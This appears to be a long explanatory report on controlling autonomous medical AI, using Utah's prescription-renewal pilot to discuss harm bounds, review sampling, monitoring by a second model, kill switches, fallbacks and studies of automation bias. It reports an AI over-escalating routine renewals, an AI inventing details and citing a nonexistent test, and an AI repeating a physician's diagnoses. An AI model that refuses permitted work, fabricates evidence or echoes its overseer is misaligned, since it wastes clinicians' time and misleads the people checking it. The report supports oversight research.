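Before removing approval, a state or hospital needs to know how often the system would cause harm without it. Suppose that each renewal has the same chance p of causing harm and that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n renewals is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

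(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n.

The clean run would be unlikely if the rate were above this bound, but it is consistent with any lower rate. The table applies the bound to the hypothetical clinic, where the system sends 960 renewals in an eight-hour day.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful renewals a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 134 |
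| 250 | 1.2% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A phase one with no observed harm would therefore still be compatible with 11 harmful renewals a day in this clinic. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but 250 cases are too few to show that. A system that harmed one patient in 100 would have about an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without harming anyone. If one harm occurred in the 250, the upper bound on the harm rate would rise to about 1.9%.

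The bound for a single type of medicine is much weaker. If only 20 of the 250 patients take a blood thinner, their clean renewals leave an upper bound of 14% for blood thinners. Lowering the bound to 1.2% for every class would take 250 patients with clean renewals in each. Because they share one medical history, several renewals for the same patient provide less evidence than the same number spread over different patients.

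Phase one is also limited as evidence because the physician stops the errors she notices, so an absence of harm reflects the performance of the system and the physician together. It doesn't show what would happen if she reviewed orders only after they went through. The number of orders she had to stop, together with an estimate of the errors she missed, is better evidence. Utah's 13 flagged renewals are a better guide to readiness for phase two than Doctronic's report of no adverse events.

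That report also depends on the company learning of harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell the state about any adverse outcome it learns of, but a patient who faints from low blood pressure and goes to hospital may never mention an online renewal. Calling a random sample of patients a month later, or matching renewals to hospital admissions, would test a claim of "no harm" more directly than counting complaints.

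### What a sample can miss

In phase three, physicians would read 5–10% of renewals each month. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous error about once in 1,000. A 10% sample contains 100 cases, and the chance that it includes at least one such error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. With a 5% sample, the chance is 4.9%. At 100 cases a month, the clinic would need about 30 months for a 95% chance of sampling at least one error. If the physicians catch only 60% of the errors they read, they would need about 50 months for the same chance of catching one.

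The same sample is good at finding common faults. If an update causes errors in 3% of renewals, a random sample of 100 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Sampling can therefore reveal a serious, widespread problem within a month or so, but it is unlikely to catch a rare error, even a fatal one.

A clinic can get more out of the same 100 reviews by reviewing riskier medicines more often. If 50 of the 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners, physicians can read all of those and take the other 50 at random from the remaining 950. They then read every renewal that has an error with a blood thinner, but an error elsewhere has about a 5% chance of being read instead of 10%. This is worthwhile if most of the other medicines are antihistamines and vitamins.

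Utah's plan adds continuous monitoring to the sample. Under the agreement, another AI model reviews every patient interaction, and automated alerts flag possible medication errors, dangerous drug interactions and signs that a patient is deteriorating. This could catch a rare error that a 10% sample would miss, such as a patient mentioning black stools in a conversation that the first model misread. But the second model reads the same conversation, so if the patient doesn't know that her potassium is high, neither model will detect it. Pharmacists' referrals are valuable because a pharmacist may know something about the patient that she didn't type into the app. A monthly count of those referrals could also reveal a problem early, if pharmacists have time to make them.

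### A scope of practice and a safety case

An automation scope of practice is a written statement of which actions an AI system may take without approval, for which patients, with what information, and when it must hand over to a person. It limits the system much as a professional licence limits what a nurse or pharmacist may do alone. An autonomy safety case has to justify that scope with an argument, supported by evidence, that the system can do this work without approval at an acceptable rate of harm.

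Utah's agreement defines much of a scope of practice, including the drug list, the maximum length of a renewal and the ban on new treatment. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed narrowing that scope. It would remove flecainide, a medicine for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all raise the risk of bleeding, the system would have to ask about bleeding, signs of stroke, interacting medicines and planned procedures, and send the case to a physician if the patient answered "yes" to any question. The first fill of these three drugs would last 30 days. The patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that, and have current laboratory results on file before each release. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, Doctronic would need a recent blood test on file and a physician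 visit at day 90.

According to the state's later slides, one drug has come off the list and the process for certain others is now clearer. The memo has some gaps that are hard to explain. It has no special rule for ticagrelor, which is on the list and also raises the risk of bleeding. It also doesn't require a potassium test for patients taking lisinopril with spironolactone, although Doctronic's interaction check should flag that pair.

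Utah has much less of a safety case. The agreement names three benchmarks for phase one: the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often orders reach the pharmacy successfully. It sets no pass mark for any of them. Only physician agreement bears directly on safety, and Doctronic could raise the approval rate by loosening the escalation rules. Officials will therefore have to judge whether phase one has gone well enough without a threshold below which they must fail it.

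A safety case for lisinopril alone might begin with the claim that harmful errors occur in fewer than one renewal in 1,000 among patients with a normal potassium result from the past year. The clinic would need about 3,000 renewals without a harmful error to support that claim directly, so it would probably have to combine a smaller number with other evidence. It could plant test cases with known errors, have physicians who don't work for the vendor review a sample, and follow up with patients after their renewals. The safety case should also state in advance what would make approval required again, such as two missed hospital letters in a month. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* noted early on that Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation, but the state has since started one, which fills part of this gap.

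A safety case also applies only to the system that produced the evidence. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many escalations overcautious. This may well be an improvement, but the additional approvals would be cases that the old version escalated to a physician, so the earlier record of unescalated renewals doesn't include them. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned more broadly about vendors making significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it received at the start.

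It is sensible to restore approval only for whatever has changed. If Doctronic relaxes its rule on overdue blood tests, physicians could approve renewals for patients with overdue tests until those cases have their own record, while lisinopril renewals with recent results continue as before. Utah was similarly cautious with a new type of task in October 2026, when it authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

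## Stopping the system and carrying on without it

Requiring approval again for one kind of renewal is a mild way to stop an AI system. If the system is sending out wrong orders, the clinic needs a faster one. It also needs a fallback, a way to do the work while the automation is stopped or restricted, because patients will still run out of tablets.

### Four levels of stopping

A clinic can stop a single order or the whole system. The table lists four proposed levels of stop for the renewal clinic. The times are targets, which the clinic would have to confirm by testing.

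| Level | Who may order it | Signal | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt one action | The clinician on duty or the pharmacist | A fault in this order | Seconds inside the clinic, longer once the pharmacy has the order |
| Restrict a function, such as all lisinopril renewals | The clinician on duty | The same fault in two or three orders | Under a minute |
| Return to advice only (A1) | The clinician on duty, who then tells the clinical lead | Faults in how the system prepares or sends orders | Under a minute for the software, several minutes for staff to start writing orders |
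| Switch off | The clinician on duty or the on-call engineer | Wrong patient data, a security breach or misleading advice | Under a minute for the software, perhaps an hour for the full fallback |

Limiting the system to giving advice makes sense only if its recommendations are still sound, for example when it chooses the right medicine but sends the wrong quantity. If it is reading another patient's test results, its advice will be wrong as well. Staff who see that advice may follow it out of automation bias, so the clinic should switch the system off completely.

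A clinic with only an on/off switch will hesitate to use it, because switching the system off delays 120 requests an hour to prevent a few bad orders. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product that can halt just a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product also blocks the agent's credentials, which limits what the agent can do if it keeps running.

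Stopping the system should require less authority than restarting it. An unnecessary stop usually delays tablets by a few hours, but more wrong orders can go out while staff wait for a manager to answer the phone.

### How many orders go out first

The number of orders sent during a fault is the sending rate multiplied by the time it takes to notice the fault, decide to stop the system and stop it. The clinic's system sends two renewal orders a minute. If a fault begins at 9:00, someone notices it at noon, staff spend 20 minutes deciding whether to stop the system, and the switch takes 35 seconds to work, about 400 orders go out. Of these, 360 go out before anyone notices the fault, 40 while staff decide and one before the switch takes effect.

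OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the 35 seconds as the maximum time between an order to halt a research job and the end of the model's output. That doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't clear the alert within 30 minutes, which is about 50 times as long. This rule at least ensures that the process stops if nobody responds.

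Rollback, returning software to an earlier version, is slower than a switch. The engineering blog post *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy* (tianpan.co, 2026) puts a standard rollback at 20 to 40 minutes from alert to recovery. In the clinic, another 40 to 80 orders would go out in that time. Rollback does not affect orders already sent, and it helps only if the earlier version is safe.

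### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the stockbroker Knight Capital's failure of 1 August 2012 in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In the days before the failure, it installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

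The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders for shares that customers had already finished trading.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the router after 35 seconds would have limited the loss to about $6 million, although losses in a real market don't build up so evenly.

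Staff had a chance to notice the fault before trading began. From about 8:01, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but they generally didn't review messages of that type. When trading opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight hadn't linked that limit to the flow of orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

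Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because those servers then began running Power Peg too.

Staff had to understand the fault to repair it correctly, but they could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another trading group. The company agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

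### Orders already under way

When the renewal clinic stops its system at 12:20, it has about 400 suspect orders to trace. Staff should hold or cancel the orders they can, wait for the pharmacy to confirm each cancellation, and phone the patients who already have the tablets, starting with those on the most dangerous medicines. Knight faced a similar task. After its router stopped, it still held unwanted positions worth billions of dollars, and its loss came from those positions.

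Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues for setting an agent's permissions according to whether people can undo its actions. This would also make the agent easier to stop, because fewer irreversible actions would be under way.

A stop can leave an order half finished. To replace a 90-day prescription with a 30-day one, the system may cancel the first and then send the second. If the stop falls between those steps, the patient has no prescription. Before it halts, the software should send the new prescription or restore the old one, or at least put the case at the top of the clinician's list.

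A halt can also cause the opposite problem, a duplicate order. If the system halts after the pharmacy receives an order but before the pharmacy's reply arrives, it may treat the order as unsent when it restarts and send it again. Each order needs a permanent number that the pharmacy's software can recognise, and the clinic should check for a reply before resending anything. Knight's failure was of this kind, because one part of its systems had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

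A stop command also has to reach every copy of the software, which it can't do if the network has failed. ClawForge's *Why AI assistants need a kill switch*, a vendor's article, recommends regular check-ins and a safe default. In the clinic, each copy could check once a minute whether it may continue, and stop sending orders if it received no answer. Stopping by default suits renewals, most of which can wait, but it would be dangerous for a device that keeps a patient alive.

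Other systems may depend on the output. Suppose an AI system marks brain scans that may show bleeding and moves them up the radiologist's list. If staff switch it off and the list looks the same, the radiologist may take the absence of marks to mean that no scan is urgent. The screen should therefore state that AI triage is off. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed* (2026) recommends choosing the fallback when designing a feature and giving the switch a separate setting for each reduced level of service, so that the engineer on call doesn't have to improvise one.

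### Conditions for restarting

Censinet, a vendor of risk-management software, says that many health systems have no one clearly responsible for detecting a failure, shutting the tool down, running the fallback and restarting. The restart needs particular care because staff with a long queue will want the system back. Someone who isn't responsible for the queue should authorise the restart.

Before restarting the renewal system, the clinic should find the cause of the fault, test the corrected version on the cases that failed, and account for every order that was under way. Requests that waited during the stop need a fresh check of the record, like any held order. The system could then restart at A2 with a few low-risk medicines and regain A3 only after physicians have reviewed enough of its orders. AI companies also restart in stages. Forkast reported that during a 2026 pause in training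 at OpenAI, some lower-risk work had partly resumed while the largest training run remained on hold.

### How insulin pumps hand control back

People with type 1 diabetes often deal with a partial stop, in which the automation stops but insulin delivery continues. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and software that adjusts the dose. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G changes the background insulin every five minutes and gives correction doses automatically, but the user still has to enter meals. Cutting off insulin completely would endanger the user, so when the device leaves automatic mode, it returns to preprogrammed background rates.

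An older model, the 670G, shows the conditions for leaving automatic mode most clearly. It handed over control if glucose stayed above 300 mg/dL for an hour or above 250 for three hours (the usual target is 70 to 180). If automatic delivery stayed at its maximum for four hours or its minimum for two and a half, the pump switched to a safe fixed rate for 90 minutes and then handed over control. These limits are sensible, because a long spell at either extreme may mean that the sensor is wrong or that insulin isn't getting through.

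*Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a crossover trial of two insulins in this pump, recorded 1,194 exits from automatic mode. High glucose caused 30% of them, and users caused another 15% by switching the mode off or suspending the pump. Users therefore often had to take over when their glucose was already well above target.

The user then has to check her glucose with a finger prick, decide on any correction dose herself and deal with the cause, which may mean calibrating or replacing the sensor. Missing calibrations and expired sensors were among the most common reasons for an exit in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial of the newer type of system. About a quarter of the exits happened overnight, when the person taking over may have been asleep.

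*Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 4,120 users in nine countries. Users averaged 0.9 exits from automatic mode a week, or about one every eight days. They started 0.5 a week themselves, and the system started the other 0.4. They spent 94.1% of the time in automatic mode, which leaves about ten hours a week outside it. The fallback therefore has to be safe for hours at a time. Most of the researchers worked for Medtronic. The data date from 2020 and 2021 and don't show how many people stopped using the device.

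Exits can be much more frequent. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, they fell from 8.4 to 4.2 a week within three months and then stayed level. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children, ten of whom stopped using the automation. Time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months. Repeated interruptions may have contributed. Medtronic changed the exit conditions for the 780G partly to reduce the burden on users. With fewer exits, though, users get less practice at taking over.

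### Rehearsing the stop

Pump users find out every week or so whether their fallback works. A hospital may run an AI system for two years without stopping it, and until someone tries, the hospital can only assume that its stop procedure works. Several faults can go unnoticed while the automation is working. The night clinician may not have permission to use the switch, the system may already have sent a batch of orders to another server, or the paper form for manual renewals may be three versions out of date.

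*Healthcare Cyber Resilience* (2026), a report by the investment firm Team8, describes companies that break their own systems on purpose. Visa holds regular "disaster days" to test recovery, and Netflix randomly disables working servers. Hospitals have to be more careful, and *Handling change during operation*, the University of York's guidance on AI in health care, recommends simulations away from patients as well as dry runs where care takes place. The renewal clinic could stop the system on a quiet afternoon with extra staff present, then record when the last order went out and when the clinician completed the first manual renewal.

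Rehearsals have risks of their own. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend. One of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by adding a check of the test data to a checklist and making some narrow changes to that system, but in the ten months before the router failed, it didn't ask more broadly whether it could prevent wrong orders.

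Bruce (2026), in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that some health systems plan the off switch before launch, according to Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health technology leaders. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog, reproduces similar comments from UCHealth in Colorado. UCHealth's agents handle administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing, and they have an immediate kill switch and no access to ordering. They start in a "shadow-like mode" and gain autonomy only after proving accurate. Keeping agents away from ordering probably protects patients more than the switch does, because staff who stop a scheduling agent have no wrong medication orders to trace.

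Leaders on a panel covered in the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) treated autonomy as something to adjust by degrees, which fits a switch with several positions. A fallback also needs to give clinicians information. Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records* describes a separate, read-only copy of the patient record for use when the main system or the hospital network is down. With it, a clinician could still see the last potassium result but would need another way to send the prescription.

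### Whether people can take over

All these plans assume that someone can do the work. The University of York warns that health professionals may lose situational awareness when they are no longer part of the moment-to-moment work, much like Bainbridge's operators, who needed time to work out what the plant was doing. The university recommends a written handover procedure. In the renewal clinic, the handover screen should show why the system stopped, which orders are suspect and how many days of tablets each waiting patient has left.

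The clinician also needs enough time. Suppose 120 renewal requests arrive each hour and she takes four minutes to write each renewal without the system. She can complete 15 an hour, so after three hours she has finished 45 of 360 and 315 patients are waiting. Even a highly skilled clinician can't clear that queue alone. The fallback has to put patients in order of urgency, bring in other staff and use emergency supplies from pharmacists where the law allows.

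Skill loss is harder to measure. The most widely discussed evidence comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible polyps during colonoscopy, then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

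Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, doctors working without it found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The doctors were experienced, and the comparison closely matches what happens when a hospital switches its AI off.

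The study was observational, however, and other things may have changed too. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London replied that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. Detection with AI was also only 25.3%, below the rate before its introduction, although trials have generally found that such tools raise detection. That result could reflect a different mix of patients, more tired doctors or a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The study gives hospitals good reason to measure unassisted performance, but it doesn't establish that three months of AI use made these doctors worse.

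*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports on hospital safeguards meant to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to do a task without AI before they use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. This rule ensures that staff have the skill at the start, but they can still lose it over the following years. The renewal clinic could have each clinician write renewals without the system for an hour every month and compare her speed and errors with earlier sessions. Those hours would also show how many staff the fallback needs.

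## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

A clinician can refuse a bad order or stop a faulty system only if she notices that something is wrong. Hospitals that rely on her review as their safeguard are making an argument with four premises:

1. She can see the error from what is in front of her.
2. She reaches her own judgement instead of adopting the system's.
3. She is free to act on that judgement when the two differ.
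4. Her decisions improve the results on balance.

A reviewer catches an error only if the first three premises all hold. If she sees 80% of the errors, holds to her own view in 80% of those cases, and acts on it in 80% of the cases that remain, she catches only 51% of the errors. The fourth premise also takes into account the correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones.

### Seeing the error

In November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues published the most direct test of the first two premises, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The participants are described as physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students, about 40% were residents and only 23% were experienced doctors. The researchers told them that the AI had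 been 96% accurate in validation.

Each participant heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI's recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had failed.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were correct only when they rejected the recommendation. They therefore caught 58% of the AI's errors in that block and accepted the other 42%.

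Few participants realised that the system had deteriorated. Six (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes. This is a serious problem for any stopping procedure that relies on clinicians to spot a pattern, because people can reject one bad output after another without concluding that the system is at fault.

Errors in written text can be harder to catch. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They detected 15.8% of the details the model had made up (hallucinations), and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when the stakes were higher. The study used simulated encounters, and experienced doctors might catch more.

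When an AI misreads a heart recording, the evidence of the error is in the recording, but an invented detail can look just like a true one until someone checks the source. Ashoo, a physician, separates three checks: whether the source exists and contains the claim, whether the AI interpreted it correctly, and whether the conclusion follows for this patient. For a lisinopril renewal, the clinician can make the first check by opening the hospital letter, but for the third she more or less has to work through the case again.

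Reviewers probably catch more errors when they have the source at hand. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's drafts had the full interview transcript, and they consistently corrected invented details.

### When the AI's mistake hides itself

A reviewer who misses an error in one case might still discover the system's fault from her patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 participants who said they were doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each a new drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, and participants learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

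In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated the drug on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The doctors' own choices helped hide the mistake. At those treatment rates, a doctor would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the other 30. The labels would seem right, but the second group would have done worse only because the doctor had given fewer of them a drug that worked. To find the error, she would have had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

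That can't explain the second experiment, in which 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. About 21 patients in each group would have recovered, yet the doctors rated the useless drug at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following a classification can be sensible when you know nothing else about a disease. These doctors had no patient histories and no information about whether the AI had passed any tests. This excuses their first few decisions better than their ratings after 60 outcomes. A clinic that acts on an AI's label faces the same difficulty. If it refuses renewals to everyone the system labels high-risk, it never sees how those patients would have done on the tablets.

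### Judging independently

Automation bias can take two forms. A reviewer may not examine the evidence because the system has already given an answer, or she may examine it, reach the right conclusion and then abandon that conclusion for the system's. Requiring reviewers to examine the evidence prevents the first form, but the heart-sound experiment suggests that it does little to prevent the second.

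Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to classify each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and then let them change their answer. The accuracy of their first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so they could still recognise the murmurs even when the visual trace didn't match. Their final answers did become less accurate, and in the last block 52% were correct, compared with 65% in the group that saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, that difference is too uncertain to show that judging first lowers accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped.

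The participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. In the last block, its recommendation always contradicted them when they were right and agreed with them when they were wrong. A participant who believed the 96% figure could easily have concluded that her own hearing was at fault. Schlicker and colleagues offer a similar explanation but call it tentative.

An earlier study found the same weakness in radiologists. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, their false-negative rate was 2.7% without AI. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, that rate rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the result. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, the false-positive rate rose from 51.4% to at least 80.5%. Dratsch and colleagues published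 a mammography experiment on automation bias in 2023. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats simulated readings like these as weaker evidence than trials in real screening programmes.

Errors in a language model's suggestions can also worsen doctors' diagnostic reasoning. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases. Half of them had access to accurate AI suggestions for every case. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. In one of these, the patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test that did not appear in the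 case. Doctors with the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

The AI's judgement may not be independent of the clinician's. Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft had 70 US physicians either give their own diagnoses first or see the AI's first. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, an AI that had seen a physician's list repeated all three of her diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI answered first, the two lists overlapped completely in only 3% of cases. A clinician who enters her own diagnosis before asking for a second opinion may therefore mistake a repetition of her view for independent confirmation.

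### Freedom to disagree

A reviewer who is sure the system has made an error may still worry about the consequences of being wrong. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on research by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues into how juries might judge such a reviewer.

In the first study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed that caused permanent damage. In the other, he had missed a lung cancer that killed the patient. The radiologist was wrong in every version, and the researchers varied only what participants read about the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim give these results for the brain bleed:

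| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 73% |

Participants judged the same mistake by a radiologist very differently depending on what the software had reported. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient's family when the AI had flagged the tumour. Telling participants the AI's error rate also helped radiologists who had disagreed with it. Bernstein thinks many people assume that AI gets everything right, and that learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it.

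These findings concern a doctor who dismisses a warning. A radiologist who suspects that the AI has missed a bleed can order another scan at little legal risk, but one who dismisses the AI's flag as a false alarm risks his own record if he is wrong. Fear of being sued should therefore make reviewers reluctant to correct an AI's false alarms but leave them fairly free to correct its omissions. Bernstein expects some reviewers to order unnecessary scans rather than dismiss a flag.

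*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes the same dilemma in a thyroid clinic. An endocrinologist sees a nodule on ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a biopsy he doesn't need. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a late cancer diagnosis if the algorithm was right.

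Following the AI appears to be legally safer for doctors. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an older experiment with 2,000 US adults. The results suggested that doctors who accept an AI's advice to use a nonstandard treatment have less to fear from a lawsuit than many of them think.

Reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result can reduce a radiologist's legal risk when disagreeing with it. Bernstein and his colleagues gave nearly 300 new mock jurors the brain-bleed case, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. 75% found against the radiologist when he had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when he had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

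Reading a short description is very different from sitting through a trial, and Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents. But doctors act on what they expect a jury to do, so fear of liability can restrict them before any court has ruled. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws would make it easier for clinicians to disagree with an AI, but depending on their wording, they could also give clinicians less reason to check its work.

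### Better than the AI, or no worse than the doctor

Whether review improves results depends on what a hospital compares it with. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards. The first requires the clinician and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the second requires them to do no worse than the clinician would without AI.

| Test | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than unaided clinicians? |
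|---|---|---|
| Written diagnostic cases with GPT-4 | No: 76% against 92% | Yes: 76% against 74% |
| Heart sounds, AI 90% reliable | No: 81% against 90% | The researchers report no shortfall |
| Heart sounds, AI 60% reliable or worse | Yes | No |
| Swedish breast screening | Not tested | Yes: 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women against 5.0 |

The GPT-4 and breast-screening results come from randomised trials that Sánchez reviews. GPT-4 is now an old model, and stronger models will make the first standard harder to meet unless clinicians also get better at recognising when the AI is right.

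In the heart-sound experiment, clinicians using the AI did worse than the AI alone when it worked well. When it worked badly, they did better than the AI alone, but that means little, since anyone who is sometimes right will outperform a system that is never right. Human review has to work as a safeguard when the system fails, and in those cases the clinicians would have done better without the AI.

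When the AI worked well, people made its results worse by rejecting correct answers. In the first block, the AI gave one wrong answer out of ten, while participants gave about 1.9. At most one of the participants' errors came from accepting the AI's mistake. The other 0.9 or more came from rejecting correct recommendations, so participants rejected at least one in ten of the AI's correct answers. The physicians who edited g-AMIE's drafts also made some of the diagnoses worse.

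These figures make it possible to estimate when such a reviewer is worth having. While the AI is 90% reliable, adding her lowers accuracy by about 8.6 percentage points. When it fails completely, she raises accuracy from 0% to 58.3%. If the AI is in its failed state for a share x of the cases, she breaks even when:

58.3x = 8.6(1 − x), so x is about 13%

On accuracy alone, then, this reviewer would be worth having only if the system were completely broken more than an eighth of the time. If it failed only partly, she would have fewer errors to correct, so the failures would have to be even more frequent. Giving a missed heart defect more weight than an unnecessary referral could lower this threshold, provided that she mostly catches missed defects. More skilled reviewers would also lower it, although Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference in their small sample.

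The right standard for judging human review depends on what the hospital would do otherwise. If it is considering letting the AI act alone, it needs to know whether the reviewer improves on the AI. If it is introducing AI to work that clinicians already do well, it matters more whether the reviewer and the AI together do at least as well as clinicians did alone, because patients should not be worse off than before.

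### Removing the reviewer, or asking less of her

Some critics conclude from such results that humans should stop reviewing AI decisions. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports on an article by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that keeping humans in the loop may eventually make care worse, because AI alone could outperform doctors, whether or not they use AI. Doctors disagree almost unanimously, though both groups have something to gain from their position. In a survey by the physician network Sermo, 99% of doctors wanted to keep the final say over AI-assisted recommendations.

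The trials don't settle whether doctors catch the system's errors. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can beat people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning, but notes that many participants in those studies had never used an advanced language model and that the tests covered only a narrow part of clinical work. It calls for studies in live clinics.

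In *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to treating clinicians as a failsafe. They argue that clinician review lets companies bring AI into use quickly but moves responsibility for safety from developers to clinicians, who are already caring for patients at the limits of their time and attention. Clinicians would also have to detect errors in systems whose workings they can't inspect, and to judge what each output means for the patient. A viewpoint in *The Lancet*, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), similarly describes much of this oversight as symbolic.

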